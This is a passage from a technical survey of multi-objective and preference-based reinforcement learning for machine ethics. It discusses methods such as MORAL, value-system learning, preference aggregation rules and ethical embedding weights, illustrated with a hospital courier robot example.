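2. Show a person two of the agent's recent episodes and ask which is better.
3. Update the distribution with the Bradley–Terry model.

To avoid the problem of scale, Peschl and colleagues divide each learned reward by the total that its own imitating agent earns. They also choose the questions carefully. Among randomly sampled pairs of episodes, MORAL picks the one with the highest value of

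$$\min\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}[1 - P(A \succ B \mid \mathbf{w})],\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}[1 - P(B \succ A \mid \mathbf{w})]\right)$$

Each term measures how much of the distribution one answer would remove, so a high minimum means that either answer would remove a large part of it. But the rule also gives two identical episodes the highest possible score, 0.5, although comparing them reveals nothing.

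For fixed weights that add up to 1, MORAL's policy has a neat interpretation. If the agent also gets a bonus for randomness, the best policy is the one that minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\tau) \,\|\, p_i(\tau)\right)$$

where $\tau$ is an episode, $p_i$ is the distribution of episodes that the model infers for demonstrator $i$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The agent therefore stays as close as it can to all the demonstrators, and closest to those with the largest weights.

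In the first experiment, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid had 75 steps to rescue six people and fight a fire. A hand-written reward encouraged it to fight the fire, and 50 demonstrations by another program showed it how to rescue people. A simulated judge always preferred the episode with more people saved and considered the fire only to break ties. After 25 comparisons, MORAL's agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps on the fire. Peschl and colleagues compared it with a 2017 method by Paul Christiano and colleagues that learns a single reward from comparisons alone. With 1,000 comparisons, that method's agent saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps on the fire. It had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward, so the gap is partly due to the extra information MORAL started with.

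The judge in this task always ranks saving people above fighting the fire. Weighted sums can't represent such lexicographic preferences in general, but they can here because there are only six people to save and a limited time to fight the fire, so a large enough weight on rescues always outweighs any gain from firefighting.

The second experiment resembles the courier problem. On a 16 × 16 grid, an agent can deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, and it should avoid breaking vases. One demonstrator helps people, the other cleans, and both avoid vases. The agent receives no explicit reward for avoiding them. Simulated judges had different target ratios of deliveries, help and cleaning, and after 25 comparisons most agents came close to their judge's target. Agents that gave more weight to deliveries broke more vases, because the hand-written delivery reward doesn't account for vases.

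Peschl and colleagues then removed the delivery reward and used a malicious judge who always preferred the episode with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. Both learned rewards are higher when vases stay intact, so no positive weighting of the two can reward breakage. This protection depends on every component being safe, and a single unsafe one, such as the delivery reward, can easily remove it.

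In tests across the various ratios, choosing questions carefully worked better than choosing them at random, and 50 random questions did worse than 25. Accuracy fell sharply once 10% of the answers were random, but carefully chosen questions with 30% random answers still did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers. No people took part in any of these experiments. MORAL also leaves the central conflict to a single judge, who decides how much each demonstrator counts.

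### Shared meanings, different priorities

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) separates what a value means from how much weight people give it. A grounding specifies what each value means in a given task, as a reward vector that the whole society shares. A value system is a set of weights on those rewards, and each group of people has its own. For example, a nurse and a porter could agree that a robot is being more cautious when it slows down at a crossing, while only the nurse thinks the caution is worth a late parcel.

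People therefore say which of two episodes accords better with a particular value, such as safety, and which they prefer overall. Their answers about particular values establish what each component means, which overall comparisons alone may leave unclear. People also answer only for themselves, whereas Mu and colleagues' teacher has to judge under weightings that may not match anyone's preferences.

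The algorithm alternates between two steps. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's answers, then adjusts the shared rewards and the groups' weights to fit the answers better. Meanwhile, an Envelope network learns a policy for each group, and people compare new episodes that this network produces. More groups fit individuals better but describe the society less concisely, so the method looks for a low value of

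$$\frac{1 - \text{representativeness}}{1 + \text{conciseness}}$$

Representativeness is the share of people's overall preferences that their group's weights predict correctly. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree, so it is low when two groups are nearly identical.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulated societies. In the first, 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights balance professionalism against saving lives at all costs. The method found four groups in most runs and five in the rest, and correctly predicted 96.8% of overall preferences on new pairs. Mu and colleagues' method, with the same grouping step added, usually found only two groups and predicted 92.2%. In the second society, 28 people with 14 sets of weights judge a car on reaching its destination, safety and comfort. The new method found between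 four and six groups and predicted 90.8% of preferences, against 89.0% for the older method. The clearest improvement was in learning what safety means, where agreement with people's judgements rose from 75% to 88%.

Two groups with different stated priorities sometimes ended up with the same policy. A larger uncertainty is whether real people agree on what each value means. The simulated people did, because the researchers gave them all the same underlying rewards. If nurses think caution means keeping away from patients and porters think it means not dropping parcels, a single reward for caution would misrepresent at least one group.

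### Choosing for people who disagree

Learning a policy for each group doesn't settle what to do when everyone shares one robot. Suppose two porters put a weight of 0.65 on parcels and a nurse puts a weight of 0.1 on them. Their utilities for the courier's policies are:

| Policy | First porter | Second porter | Nurse | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 4.7 | 1 |
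| Careful | 3.5 | 3.5 | 9 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging selects the careful option, a majority vote selects the fast one, and the rule that helps the worst-off person selects the middle one, which is nobody's first choice. All three rules use the same learned weights, so better preference learning can't settle which option to choose.

Averaging reflects how much each person gains or loses, but it requires a common scale. If the porters' utilities were twice as large, the fast option would have the highest average. A majority vote doesn't need a common scale, but it doesn't reflect how badly the nurse does under the fast option.

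*Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) combines votes with a measure of what is at stake. Its agent controls a traffic light where two roads cross. When the agent was trained only to minimise the number of stops, it never switched the light, so cars on one road waited forever. The researchers therefore trained one network to minimise stops and another to minimise waiting, and let approaching drivers vote between these goals every five seconds. In the proportional version, each goal's weight is its share of the vote. The agent multiplies each network's normalised scores for the actions by that network's weight and adds the results for each action.

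Suppose 60% vote for fewer stops, and the network for that goal scores keeping the light at 0.52 and switching it at 0.48. The other 40% vote for less waiting, and their network's scores are 0.1 and 0.9. Weighted by vote share, keeping the light gets 0.35 and switching gets 0.65. The light switches because the minority has much more to lose. Under majority voting, it would stay as it is.

Proportional voting did better than majority voting at four of the six traffic levels and equally well at one. At the remaining level, it led to fewer stops but longer waits. A network trained on an equally weighted sum of the two rewards ended up with almost no stops but very long waits. In light traffic, though, a reward that multiplied the two measures did better than voting. Korecki and colleagues' normalisation doesn't fully remove the problem of scale, since larger rewards produce more extreme scores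 and so have more influence. With only two goals, drivers have no reason to vote dishonestly, but with three or more they might.

Moral theories can take the place of voters. In 2021 Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman considered an agent whose designers are unsure which ethical theory is right and give each theory a credence, a probability that it is correct. Averaging the theories' scores by credence is a problem because a theory that counts deaths and one that counts broken promises have no common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman proposed two voting schemes. In Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory and casts votes for or against actions from a limited budget, which encourages it to save its votes for important decisions. Variance voting rescales each theory's scores by how much they vary before adding them up. They tested both schemes on small grid versions of the trolley problem,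 in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. Peschl and colleagues point out that somebody still has to write down each set of values explicitly.

Many systems combine people's preferences without anyone choosing a rule for doing so. If developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward, the outcome resembles a Borda count, as Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024. In a Borda count, an option gets one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. Suppose three staff members rank fast first, middle second and careful third, while two rank middle first, careful second and fast third. Middle gets 7 points, fast 6 and careful 2, so middle wins even though three of the five staff members prefer fast.

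MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced for language models in 2024, protects the worst-off group instead. It sorts people into groups by their preferences, learns a reward $r_g$ for each group $g$, and trains a single policy to solve

$$\max_{\pi} \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_g]$$

A rule that prioritizes the worst-off group gives a small group as much weight as a large one. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but a group that is hard to please can leave everyone else with worse results. The rule also needs a common scale to determine which group is worst off.

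### Fairness between people, not between objectives

Lorenz dominance is a weaker test of fairness that rules out some policies without always picking a winner. As Hayes and colleagues define it, one sorts people's utilities from lowest to highest, $v_{(1)} \leq v_{(2)} \leq \dots \leq v_{(N)}$, and adds them up cumulatively:

$$\mathbf{L}(\mathbf{V}) = \left(v_{(1)},\; v_{(1)} + v_{(2)},\; \dots,\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\right)$$

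A policy Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's. The first entry is the utility of the worst-off person, the second is the total for the two worst-off, and the last is the total for everyone. If the courier may also toss a coin before each shift to choose between fast and careful, the porters and the nurse have these average utilities:

| Policy | Utilities from lowest to highest | Lorenz vector |
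|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1, 6.5, 6.5 | (1, 7.5, 14) |
| Careful | 3.5, 3.5, 9 | (3.5, 7, 16) |
| Middle | 4, 4, 4 | (4, 8, 12) |
| Coin toss | 5, 5, 5 | (5, 10, 15) |

The coin toss Lorenz-dominates fast, even though both porters would be better off under fast. It also Lorenz-dominates middle, but not careful. This leaves the hospital to choose between the coin toss, which is the most equal option, and careful, which has the highest total utility. Hayes and colleagues suggest starting negotiations from a reduced set like this.

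Hayes and colleagues object to applying the same test directly to parcels and caution, because objectives are not agents and have no claim to fair treatment. A person usually cares about several objectives, and the nurse also wants medicines to arrive. A policy with 10 caution points and no extra parcels treats nobody unfairly if everyone in the hospital wants exactly that.

The objection doesn't apply when each objective stands for one person's interests. Hayes and colleagues give the example of an altruistic agent, which treats other people's interests as its own objectives and looks for a fair balance between them. The porters' and nurse's utilities also stand for individual people's interests. MORAL's learned rewards are less clear-cut, because each describes only what one person did in the demonstrations. Somebody who demonstrated cleaning may also care about helping people, so an equal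 balance between the two rewards may not be fair to either demonstrator.

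## Where do ethically motivated methods fit among the families?

MORAL could count as either inverse reinforcement learning or multi-objective learning, because it uses both. Many methods in machine ethics, the study of how machines can behave ethically, are just as hard to label. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) surveys the field's work on reinforcement learning. It lists MORAL as multi-objective and an earlier paper by MORAL's lead author as inverse reinforcement learning, although that paper has "multi-objective" in its title.

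### Counting the methods

Vishwanath and colleagues searched seven databases for papers that mentioned reinforcement learning together with a term such as "machine ethics", "roboethics" or "value alignment". They got 605 hits, and kept only relevant papers published before 4 January 2024. How many they kept is unclear, because their introduction gives the number as 62 and their account of the selection gives it as 48. Their table of learning types has 44 entries:

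| Type of learning | Entries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, such as deep Q-learning | 14 |
| Multi-objective | 13 |
| Inverse | 7 |
| Constrained or safe | 3 |
| Partially observable | 2 |
| Other | 5 |

The table has 44 entries but covers 42 papers, because two papers appear under two types. Ordinary learning is the largest group. Multi-objective and inverse learning together make up only 20 entries, although Vishwanath and colleagues write that most researchers used one of these two types. The count for constrained learning may be low partly because the search terms would have missed papers on safe reinforcement learning that never mention ethics.

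The review identifies three trends among methods that put ethics into the reward or the objective. Some add an ethical reward to the task reward, which is the reward for the agent's ordinary job. Others treat ethics as a constraint, so they may penalise bad behaviour but don't reward good behaviour. The rest train several agents together and equate ethical behaviour with what benefits the group, such as sharing food or water. This last trend concerns what the reward measures, not how to combine the agents' rewards, so the designer still has to choose between adding them up, protecting the worst-off agent and setting a minimum for each.

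Vishwanath and colleagues advise researchers to take it as established that multi-objective and constrained methods can produce much ethical behaviour, and to concentrate on how to represent ethics in them. The evidence for this advice is weaker than one might expect from the number of papers. Few teams used the same test tasks, and most compared their agents with ones that had no ethical component, so the results rarely show whether one approach works better than another.

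### One game, two labels

Two of the papers use a "vegan" version of Pac-Man but get different labels. In Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze and can sometimes eat ghosts for extra points. In the vegan version, eating ghosts is unethical. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) trains one policy to score points and another to imitate demonstrations that respect the rule, and a third component chooses between them at each step. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) trains only the policy that scores points and adds a supervisor that uses logic to check each action against a list of norms and replaces any action that breaks one.

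Vishwanath and colleagues classify the method of Noothigattu and colleagues as multi-objective and that of Neufeld and colleagues as ordinary reinforcement learning. Both labels are defensible, because Noothigattu and colleagues describe their problem as an MOMDP in which one of the rewards is hidden, and Neufeld and colleagues train their agent in the ordinary way. But the first method also fits under inverse reinforcement learning, which it uses to learn the hidden reward. Calling the second method "ordinary" leaves out the supervisor, which is its only ethical part.

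The same supervisor can also be part of a multi-objective method. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses it during training to decide when to punish the agent, and treats avoiding punishments as a separate objective. The norms and logic are the same, but they now shape what the agent learns instead of correcting the agent afterwards.

Labels based on ethical theory are no more consistent. Vishwanath and colleagues call a method deontological (based on duties) if its designers wrote down rules or norms, even if the agent then maximises a utility function. Otherwise they generally call it consequentialist (based on outcomes). They classify one 2021 paper by Manel Rodriguez-Soto, Maite Lopez-Sanchez and Juan Rodriguez-Aguilar as deontological and another as consequentialist, although both use multi-objective learning to teach agents ethical behaviour.

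### Three questions for placing a method

It is more informative to ask where the ethical information enters, whether the agent can make up for a violation by earning more task reward, and what the method guarantees. The table applies these questions to six kinds of method, including two examples not yet described. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) adds an ethical reward to the task reward and calculates how much weight the ethical reward needs. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) maximises a single reward among policies that satisfy a formula stating what the agent ought to do. The guarantees assume that training or planning finds the target policy and that the designers described the ethical requirement correctly.

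| Where the ethical information enters | Example | Can task reward buy off a violation? | What does the method guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues | Yes, unless the ethical weight is large enough for the environment | The best policy for the chosen weights |
| Ordering | *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* | No | The lowest achievable level of violations, which may not be zero |
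| Numerical constraint | Singh and colleagues' penalty method | Only within the limit, where violations cost nothing | An average below the limit, but not in every episode |
| Logical constraint | *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* | No | A policy that satisfies the formula in the model of the environment |
| Action filter | Neufeld and colleagues | No | No violation at the current step if a permitted action exists |
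| Learned preference | Noothigattu and colleagues | Usually, depending on the trade-off | Nothing beyond what the examples support |

The courier robot shows why the first two rows differ even when they lead to the same behaviour. With a weight of 0.4 on parcels and 0.6 on caution, the careful policy scores 6 and the fast one scores 4, so the robot is careful, just as it would be under a strict order with caution first. If the hospital then gives the robot a larger basket, so that the fast policy delivers 20 extra parcels instead of 10, that policy scores 8 and the robot rushes. A strict order would still select the careful policy. Anyone who relies on a calculated weight therefore has to recalculate it when the task changes.

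An action filter has a different weakness: it checks only one action at a time. No rule forbids the courier from entering an empty corridor. If a patient's bed then comes from the other end, the courier may have to choose between passing too close and blocking the way. In such cases, Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor picks the less serious violation. An agent that had learned from violations during training might have waited at the entrance.

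A method can also belong in more than one row. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) describe "normative restraining bolts", which define violations in temporal logic and attach a numerical punishment to each. Originally, designers had to find the punishments by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) turns each norm into a separate objective and calculates weights that respect the norms' priorities. This method expresses norms in logic, gives them to the agent as rewards, and offers a guarantee about minimising violations, as a method based on an ordering would.

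### The argument for several objectives

The table does not show whether ethics needs more than one objective. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) argue that it does in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. They examine ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks for constraining what AI systems do, and find that all of them require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. They show that utility functions can represent these frameworks, but argue that the usual approach of maximising the expected value of a single number gives too little support for such decisions. They propose instead keeping a vector of utilities, one for each factor, and choosing actions by a non-linear rule.

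The first step doesn't establish the conclusion by itself, because a designer can care about several things and still combine them into one reward, as with the robot arm. The argument depends on the claim that some ethical requirements can't be traded off at a fixed rate. Skalse and Abate's later theorem about ranking policies with a single Markov reward shows why this matters.

The argument therefore gives less support to multi-objective methods that add a weighted ethical reward to the task reward, since they have a vector of rewards but no non-linear rule. Their defenders can reply that an agent doesn't need to rank all policies correctly as long as the best one is ethical, and that a large enough weight can achieve this in a known environment. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, later proposed the same family of methods as a tool for pluralistic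 alignment, which aims to accommodate people whose values differ.

### Can a reward represent right and wrong?

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) object that researchers often call an agent "moral" without saying what would make it so. They turn to metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies basic concepts such as "right", "good" and "reason" and how they are related. Slavkovik was also one of the review's three authors.

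Good and bad come in degrees, and something can be neither, but on the standard view an action is either right or wrong, with no degrees or neutral middle. A reward is a number, so it can represent how good or bad an action is, or how strong the reason for it is, but it can't directly represent that the action is wrong. For example, a penalty of 3 is worse than a penalty of 1, but neither number marks the point where an action becomes wrong.

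Knoks and Slavkovik apply the concepts of right and wrong to actions and policies instead of rewards. If an agent has a separate moral reward, an action is morally right when it is part of the policy that maximises this reward. This standard is demanding. If the courier's moral reward is caution points, only the careful policy is right. The middle policy is wrong even though it earns 4 caution points, and so is the fast policy, which earns none.

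They also object to representing morality by a single number because moral reasons come in different kinds. Someone who promised to meet a friend for dinner should break the promise to save a drowning child, but the promise still counts and is why they owe the friend an apology. A single total doesn't show this. With a vector of rewards, each component can stand for a different kind of reason, so this part of the critique favours multi-objective methods.

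Knoks and Slavkovik apply their analysis to three existing approaches:

- **One moral reward.** In a 2016 paper, David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman describe an agent that doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. In one state baking earns 1, in the other killing earns 3, and the agent can ask which state it is in. The best policy is to ask first. Knoks and Slavkovik accept that a moral reward makes moral verdicts possible, but point out that in the second state this one makes killing the right thing to do.
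- **Orchestrated policies.** The reward that Noothigattu and colleagues learn from demonstrations has a weight of −0.97 for eating ghosts, but it also rewards ordinary good play. Since it mixes morality with success in the game, Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral.
- **Ranked values.** Later work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues ranks several values, including "achievement", which stands for the agent's own task. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this approach because it has several moral rewards. But they object that the ranking is the same in every situation, and that achievement isn't a moral value. Unless it comes last, the agent will sometimes put its task above a moral value.

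Knoks and Slavkovik's verdict on Noothigattu and colleagues seems too strict. One can count how many ghosts Pac-Man eats without knowing what reward produced the behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik accept that when designers start from a set of norms and stipulate that they are moral, compliance with those norms is a clear criterion. Their objection does show that the learned reward alone can't provide that criterion. Wray and colleagues' planning algorithm already addresses the complaint about fixed rankings by letting the order of objectives depend on the state.

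Designers can address the main point by drawing the line between right and wrong outside the reward. If the hospital requires at least 4 caution points, the middle and careful policies are permissible and the fast one is not. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and describes its constraint as "logical, not numeric". *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) offers one algorithm that checks whether an agent has the right obligations and another that changes its policy to meet them.

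These logical methods still rely partly on numbers. Both papers use a version of deontic logic called Expected Act Utilitarian logic, which derives what an agent ought to do from the expected utility of its options. If the designers choose the wrong utilities, the derived obligations can be wrong even when the reasoning is valid.

### Choices with no best option

An agent with a good account of right and wrong may still face two options of which neither is better. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his mother. The student finds neither option better, but they aren't equally good either, because slightly improving one wouldn't settle the choice. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

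Wang argues that agents designed to optimise can't recognise these cases. Suppose a hospital finds the courier's fast and careful policies incommensurable. A weighted sum with equal weights gives both policies a score of 5, so it treats them as equal. If the fast policy delivered one more parcel, it would score 5.5 and rank above the careful one, although the hospital still wouldn't prefer it.

A Pareto front doesn't identify hard choices either. It contains both policies, but it would also contain a policy with 1,000 parcels and 9.9 caution points alongside the careful one with 0 parcels and 10 points. Few hospitals would find it hard to choose between those two. Neither dominates the other because each is better on some objective, but people often have a clear preference between such options.

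According to Wang, this causes trouble for alignment even if everyone agrees about ethics. Experts might be certain that fairness and efficiency both matter and that no exact weighting of them is correct. An agent with one exact weighting would then misrepresent their view. People may also distrust an agent that never finds a moral decision difficult. Learning from people's choices doesn't help much, because someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked at random, or may have formed a preference only while deciding. Drago and colleagues' model partly addresses this last concern by letting people answer that two options are incomparable, but Wang doubts that most people could reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty.

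Wang's own remedy is to give the agent several reward models with slightly different weights, each representing a reasonable way to balance the objectives. If they all favour the same option, the agent takes it. If they disagree, the choice is hard. For the courier, two weightings are enough to see how this works:

| Fast policy's extra parcels | Scores with 0.4 on parcels | Scores with 0.6 on parcels | Result |
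|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fast 4, careful 6 | Fast 6, careful 4 | Hard choice |
| 11 | Fast 4.4, careful 6 | Fast 6.6, careful 4 | Still a hard choice |
| 16 | Fast 6.4, careful 6 | Fast 9.6, careful 4 | Fast is better |

It takes more than one extra parcel to settle the matter, but six are enough. Wang presents this approach only as a concept and hasn't tested it. But multi-policy methods already provide most of what it needs, because they evaluate policies under many weightings. The limitation Wang identifies therefore seems to lie more in the final rule for choosing an option than in multi-objective learning itself. Someone would still have to decide which weightings are reasonable.

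Once the agent has recognised a hard choice, it can leave the decision to a person. Wang describes a study of liver transplants that simulated hundreds of allocation policies and compared them on deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance. The researchers ruled out the dominated policies and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. This is the decision support scenario. It works well when there is time to deliberate, but a self-driving car can't leave every hard choice to its driver. The car could instead pick at random, which is fine for choosing a holiday but seems inappropriate when a life is at stake.

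Wang thinks that people resolve hard choices by deliberating and changing their priorities, and that current agents can't do this in the same way. Wang is undecided about whether anyone should build agents that can. A minority of philosophers, however, hold that hard choices are hard only because people don't know which option is better. If they are right, the agent faces uncertainty about the correct weights, and methods for handling uncertainty would be enough. Strict rankings avoid the problem by always yielding a verdict, but a designer who thinks some choices are truly hard will see that as a fault.

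### Rules, rewards and character

Virtue ethics judges agents by their character, meaning stable dispositions such as honesty and fairness. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) criticises both constraints and rewards from this standpoint. Constraints and shields require designers to write down the principles in advance, so they often work poorly when a situation is ambiguous or conditions change. They may also make an agent comply without giving it good habits. Rewards tend to reduce several moral considerations to one number, which hides the trade-offs and encourages the agent to exploit flaws in the measure.

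Ghasemi and Crowley want researchers to test whether good behaviour lasts. They suggest changing an agent's incentives or replacing the other agents it works with, then checking whether it still behaves well. One method they recommend developing is affinity-based reinforcement learning, which trains the agent to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

where $R$ is the reward and $L$ is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of a virtuous model policy. In an experiment inspired by the video game *Papers, Please*, the agent chose the virtuous action more often as $\lambda$ increased.

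A small calculation suggests that this method could fail the test of changed incentives. Suppose the model policy slows down at 90% of crossings, and the courier earns $r$ for each crossing where it rushes and nothing where it slows down. If it slows down with probability $p$, it maximises $r(1-p) - \lambda(p-0.9)^2$, and the best probability is

$$p = 0.9 - \frac{r}{2\lambda}$$

as long as this isn't negative. With $\lambda = 5$ and $r = 1$, the robot slows down at 80% of crossings. If the reward for rushing doubles and the robot retrains, that falls to 70%, and at a reward of 9 it never slows down. By the second question in the placement table, this is a method in which task reward can buy off a violation. A robot that stopped learning before the reward changed would keep its habit, but so would one trained with a weighted sum.

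Defenders of rules can answer part of the critique. Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor checks actions as they arise, so designers can change the norms without retraining the agent, though this doesn't help with situations nobody foresaw. Defenders of rules can also argue that patients need the courier to slow down, whether or not it has a good character. Defenders of multi-objective learning can reply that the objection to reducing everything to one number applies mainly to single-reward methods.

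Ghasemi and Crowley largely accept this last reply, since their proposal includes multi-objective and constrained learning. They sketch an agent that first filters out forbidden actions, then chooses between a virtue-based policy and one that aims for the best outcomes. They haven't built it, and they leave open whether such designs can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single reward in the end.

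## How do value-aligned methods turn ethics into an objective?

To turn ethics into an objective, a designer has to decide which acts earn or lose ethical reward, and how much weight that reward gets relative to the reward for the agent's ordinary task. Early methods mostly combined the two rewards in a weighted sum, but did not guarantee that the trained agent would behave ethically. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, showed how to calculate a weight that guarantees ethical behavior. They call the result an ethical environment because only the rewards change, and the agent is still an ordinary single-reward learner.

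### Task, norms and praise

Their model, the ethical MOMDP, has three rewards:

- the individual reward $R_0$, for the agent's own task;
- the normative reward $R_N$, which is never positive and punishes violations of norms;
- the evaluative reward $R_E$, which is never negative and rewards praiseworthy acts.

The last two reflect a distinction in moral philosophy between acts that are required and acts that are good but optional, such as giving to charity. Separating them is meant to stop an agent from earning praise for optional good acts while ignoring the norms.

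A policy is ethical if it achieves the highest possible total on both $R_N$ and $R_E$. It is ethical-optimal if it also earns the most individual reward of all ethical policies:

$$V_0^{\pi} = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_e} V_0^{\pi'}$$

where $\Pi_e$ is the set of ethical policies. If caution points are the courier's only ethical reward, careful is its only ethical policy. Suppose the robot also had a policy with 2 parcels and 10 caution points. Both policies would then be ethical, but only the new one would be ethical-optimal.

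This definition is stricter than everyday morality, because a policy that obeys every norm but misses one chance to earn praise doesn't count as ethical. It can be met only if a single policy achieves both maximums. Suppose the courier could earn praise for guiding a lost visitor, but only by blocking a fire door, which a norm forbids. No policy would then be ethical. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption, citing the principle that "ought implies can".

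### Calculating the weight

The next step, called ethical embedding, combines the three rewards into one:

$$R = R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E)$$

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that some finite weight $w$ makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal. Suppose an unethical policy $\rho$ earns more individual reward than the ethical-optimal policy. It has a lower ethical total, so raising $w$ eventually puts it behind. A finite problem has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a weight large enough to put all the unethical ones behind:

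$$w > \max_{\rho} \frac{V_0^{\rho} - V_0^{*}}{V_e^{*} - V_e^{\rho}}$$

Here $V_e$ is the sum of the normative and evaluative totals, and the asterisk marks the ethical-optimal policy. The fraction is the individual reward that $\rho$ gains per unit of ethical reward it loses.

Checking every policy would take too long, so the algorithm considers only those that are best for some weight:

1. Use convex hull value iteration to find the policies that are best for at least one value of $w$.
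2. Select the ones with the highest ethical total.
3. Find a value of $w$ at which these beat all the others from every state.

If the courier's reward is parcels plus $w$ times caution, $w$ works like the multiplier for a caution limit, so the careful policy is again uniquely best only when $w$ exceeds 1. At exactly 1, the agent might learn the fast policy, so the designer has to set $w$ slightly above 1.

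### The public civility game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a small grid on which two agents walk to their destinations. Garbage blocks the path of one agent, the learner. The learner can throw the garbage at the other agent, push it aside harmlessly or take it to a bin, which takes longer. Its individual reward is 20 at its destination and −1 at every other step. It loses 10 ethical points for hitting the other agent and gains 10 for using the bin.

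Three policies are best for some weight. Their totals are discounted, so the 10 points for using the bin are worth only 2.4 at the start:

| Policy | Individual | Normative | Evaluative | Best when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Obey the norm but skip the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | Between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Use the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

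The researchers set the weight to 0.71, and an agent trained with Q-learning learned to use the bin. The threshold of 0.7 doesn't measure how much civility matters, because it depends on the scale of the ethical rewards. If the designer had used rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10, the threshold would have been 7.

The smallest sufficient weight also leaves little room for error. At a weight of 0.71, using the bin scores 2.29 and skipping it scores 2.27. Q-learning can detect that difference in a tiny game, but a less exact method might not. Doubling the weight would raise the score for using the bin to 4.00 and leave the score for skipping it at 2.27.

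### A weighted sum with a strict priority as its target

This method is hard to classify because the final reward is a weighted sum, but the designer wants ethics to take strict priority. A hand-tuned penalty for jerky motion has the same mathematical form, but it lets the robot move jerkily when the gain in other rewards outweighs the penalty. The ethical weight is meant to be so high that no available violation brings enough gain to outweigh its penalty. The method is also hard to classify because the algorithm uses a multi-policy method to find the weight but then trains only one policy.

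Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule this out, because ethical embedding only has to rank the best policy first, not order all the others correctly. With a weight of 1.1, the courier's careful policy scores 11, fast scores 10 and middle scores 8.4. Careful is correctly first, but a strict order that compares caution before parcels would put middle ahead of fast. A weight above 1.5 corrects the order of these three. If random mixtures of policies are included, no weight orders every pair correctly. For example, a mixture of fast and careful that averages 6.01 parcels and 3.99 caution points should rank below middle, but this takes a weight above 201, and closer comparisons need still larger weights. An agent that doesn't quite find the best policy may therefore end up with one that a strict order would rank low.

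A finite weight may also be impractically large. If the courier had a policy with 1,000 parcels and 9.9 caution points, careful would be best only at weights above 10,000. With infinitely many options, there may be no sufficient weight at all. Suppose the courier can choose any speed, and giving up $x$ caution points gains it $\sqrt{x}$ parcels. It maximises $\sqrt{x} - wx$, so it gives up

$$x = \frac{1}{4w^2}$$

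points. That is 0.25 points at a weight of 1 and 0.0025 at a weight of 10, but never zero.

If a policy without violations exists, a large enough weight also prevents violations in individual episodes. The normative reward is never positive, so its average can be zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. If some violations are unavoidable, however, the method minimises only their average punishment. Singh and colleagues point out that readers can't tell from average totals of reward and violations whether a method controls violations in each episode or only on average.

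### Ranking several values

Most people care about more than one moral value. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to a ranked list of values, each with its own reward. The agent's own task, "achievement", may not come first. An ethical policy is now one that is best under the lexicographic ordering of these values.

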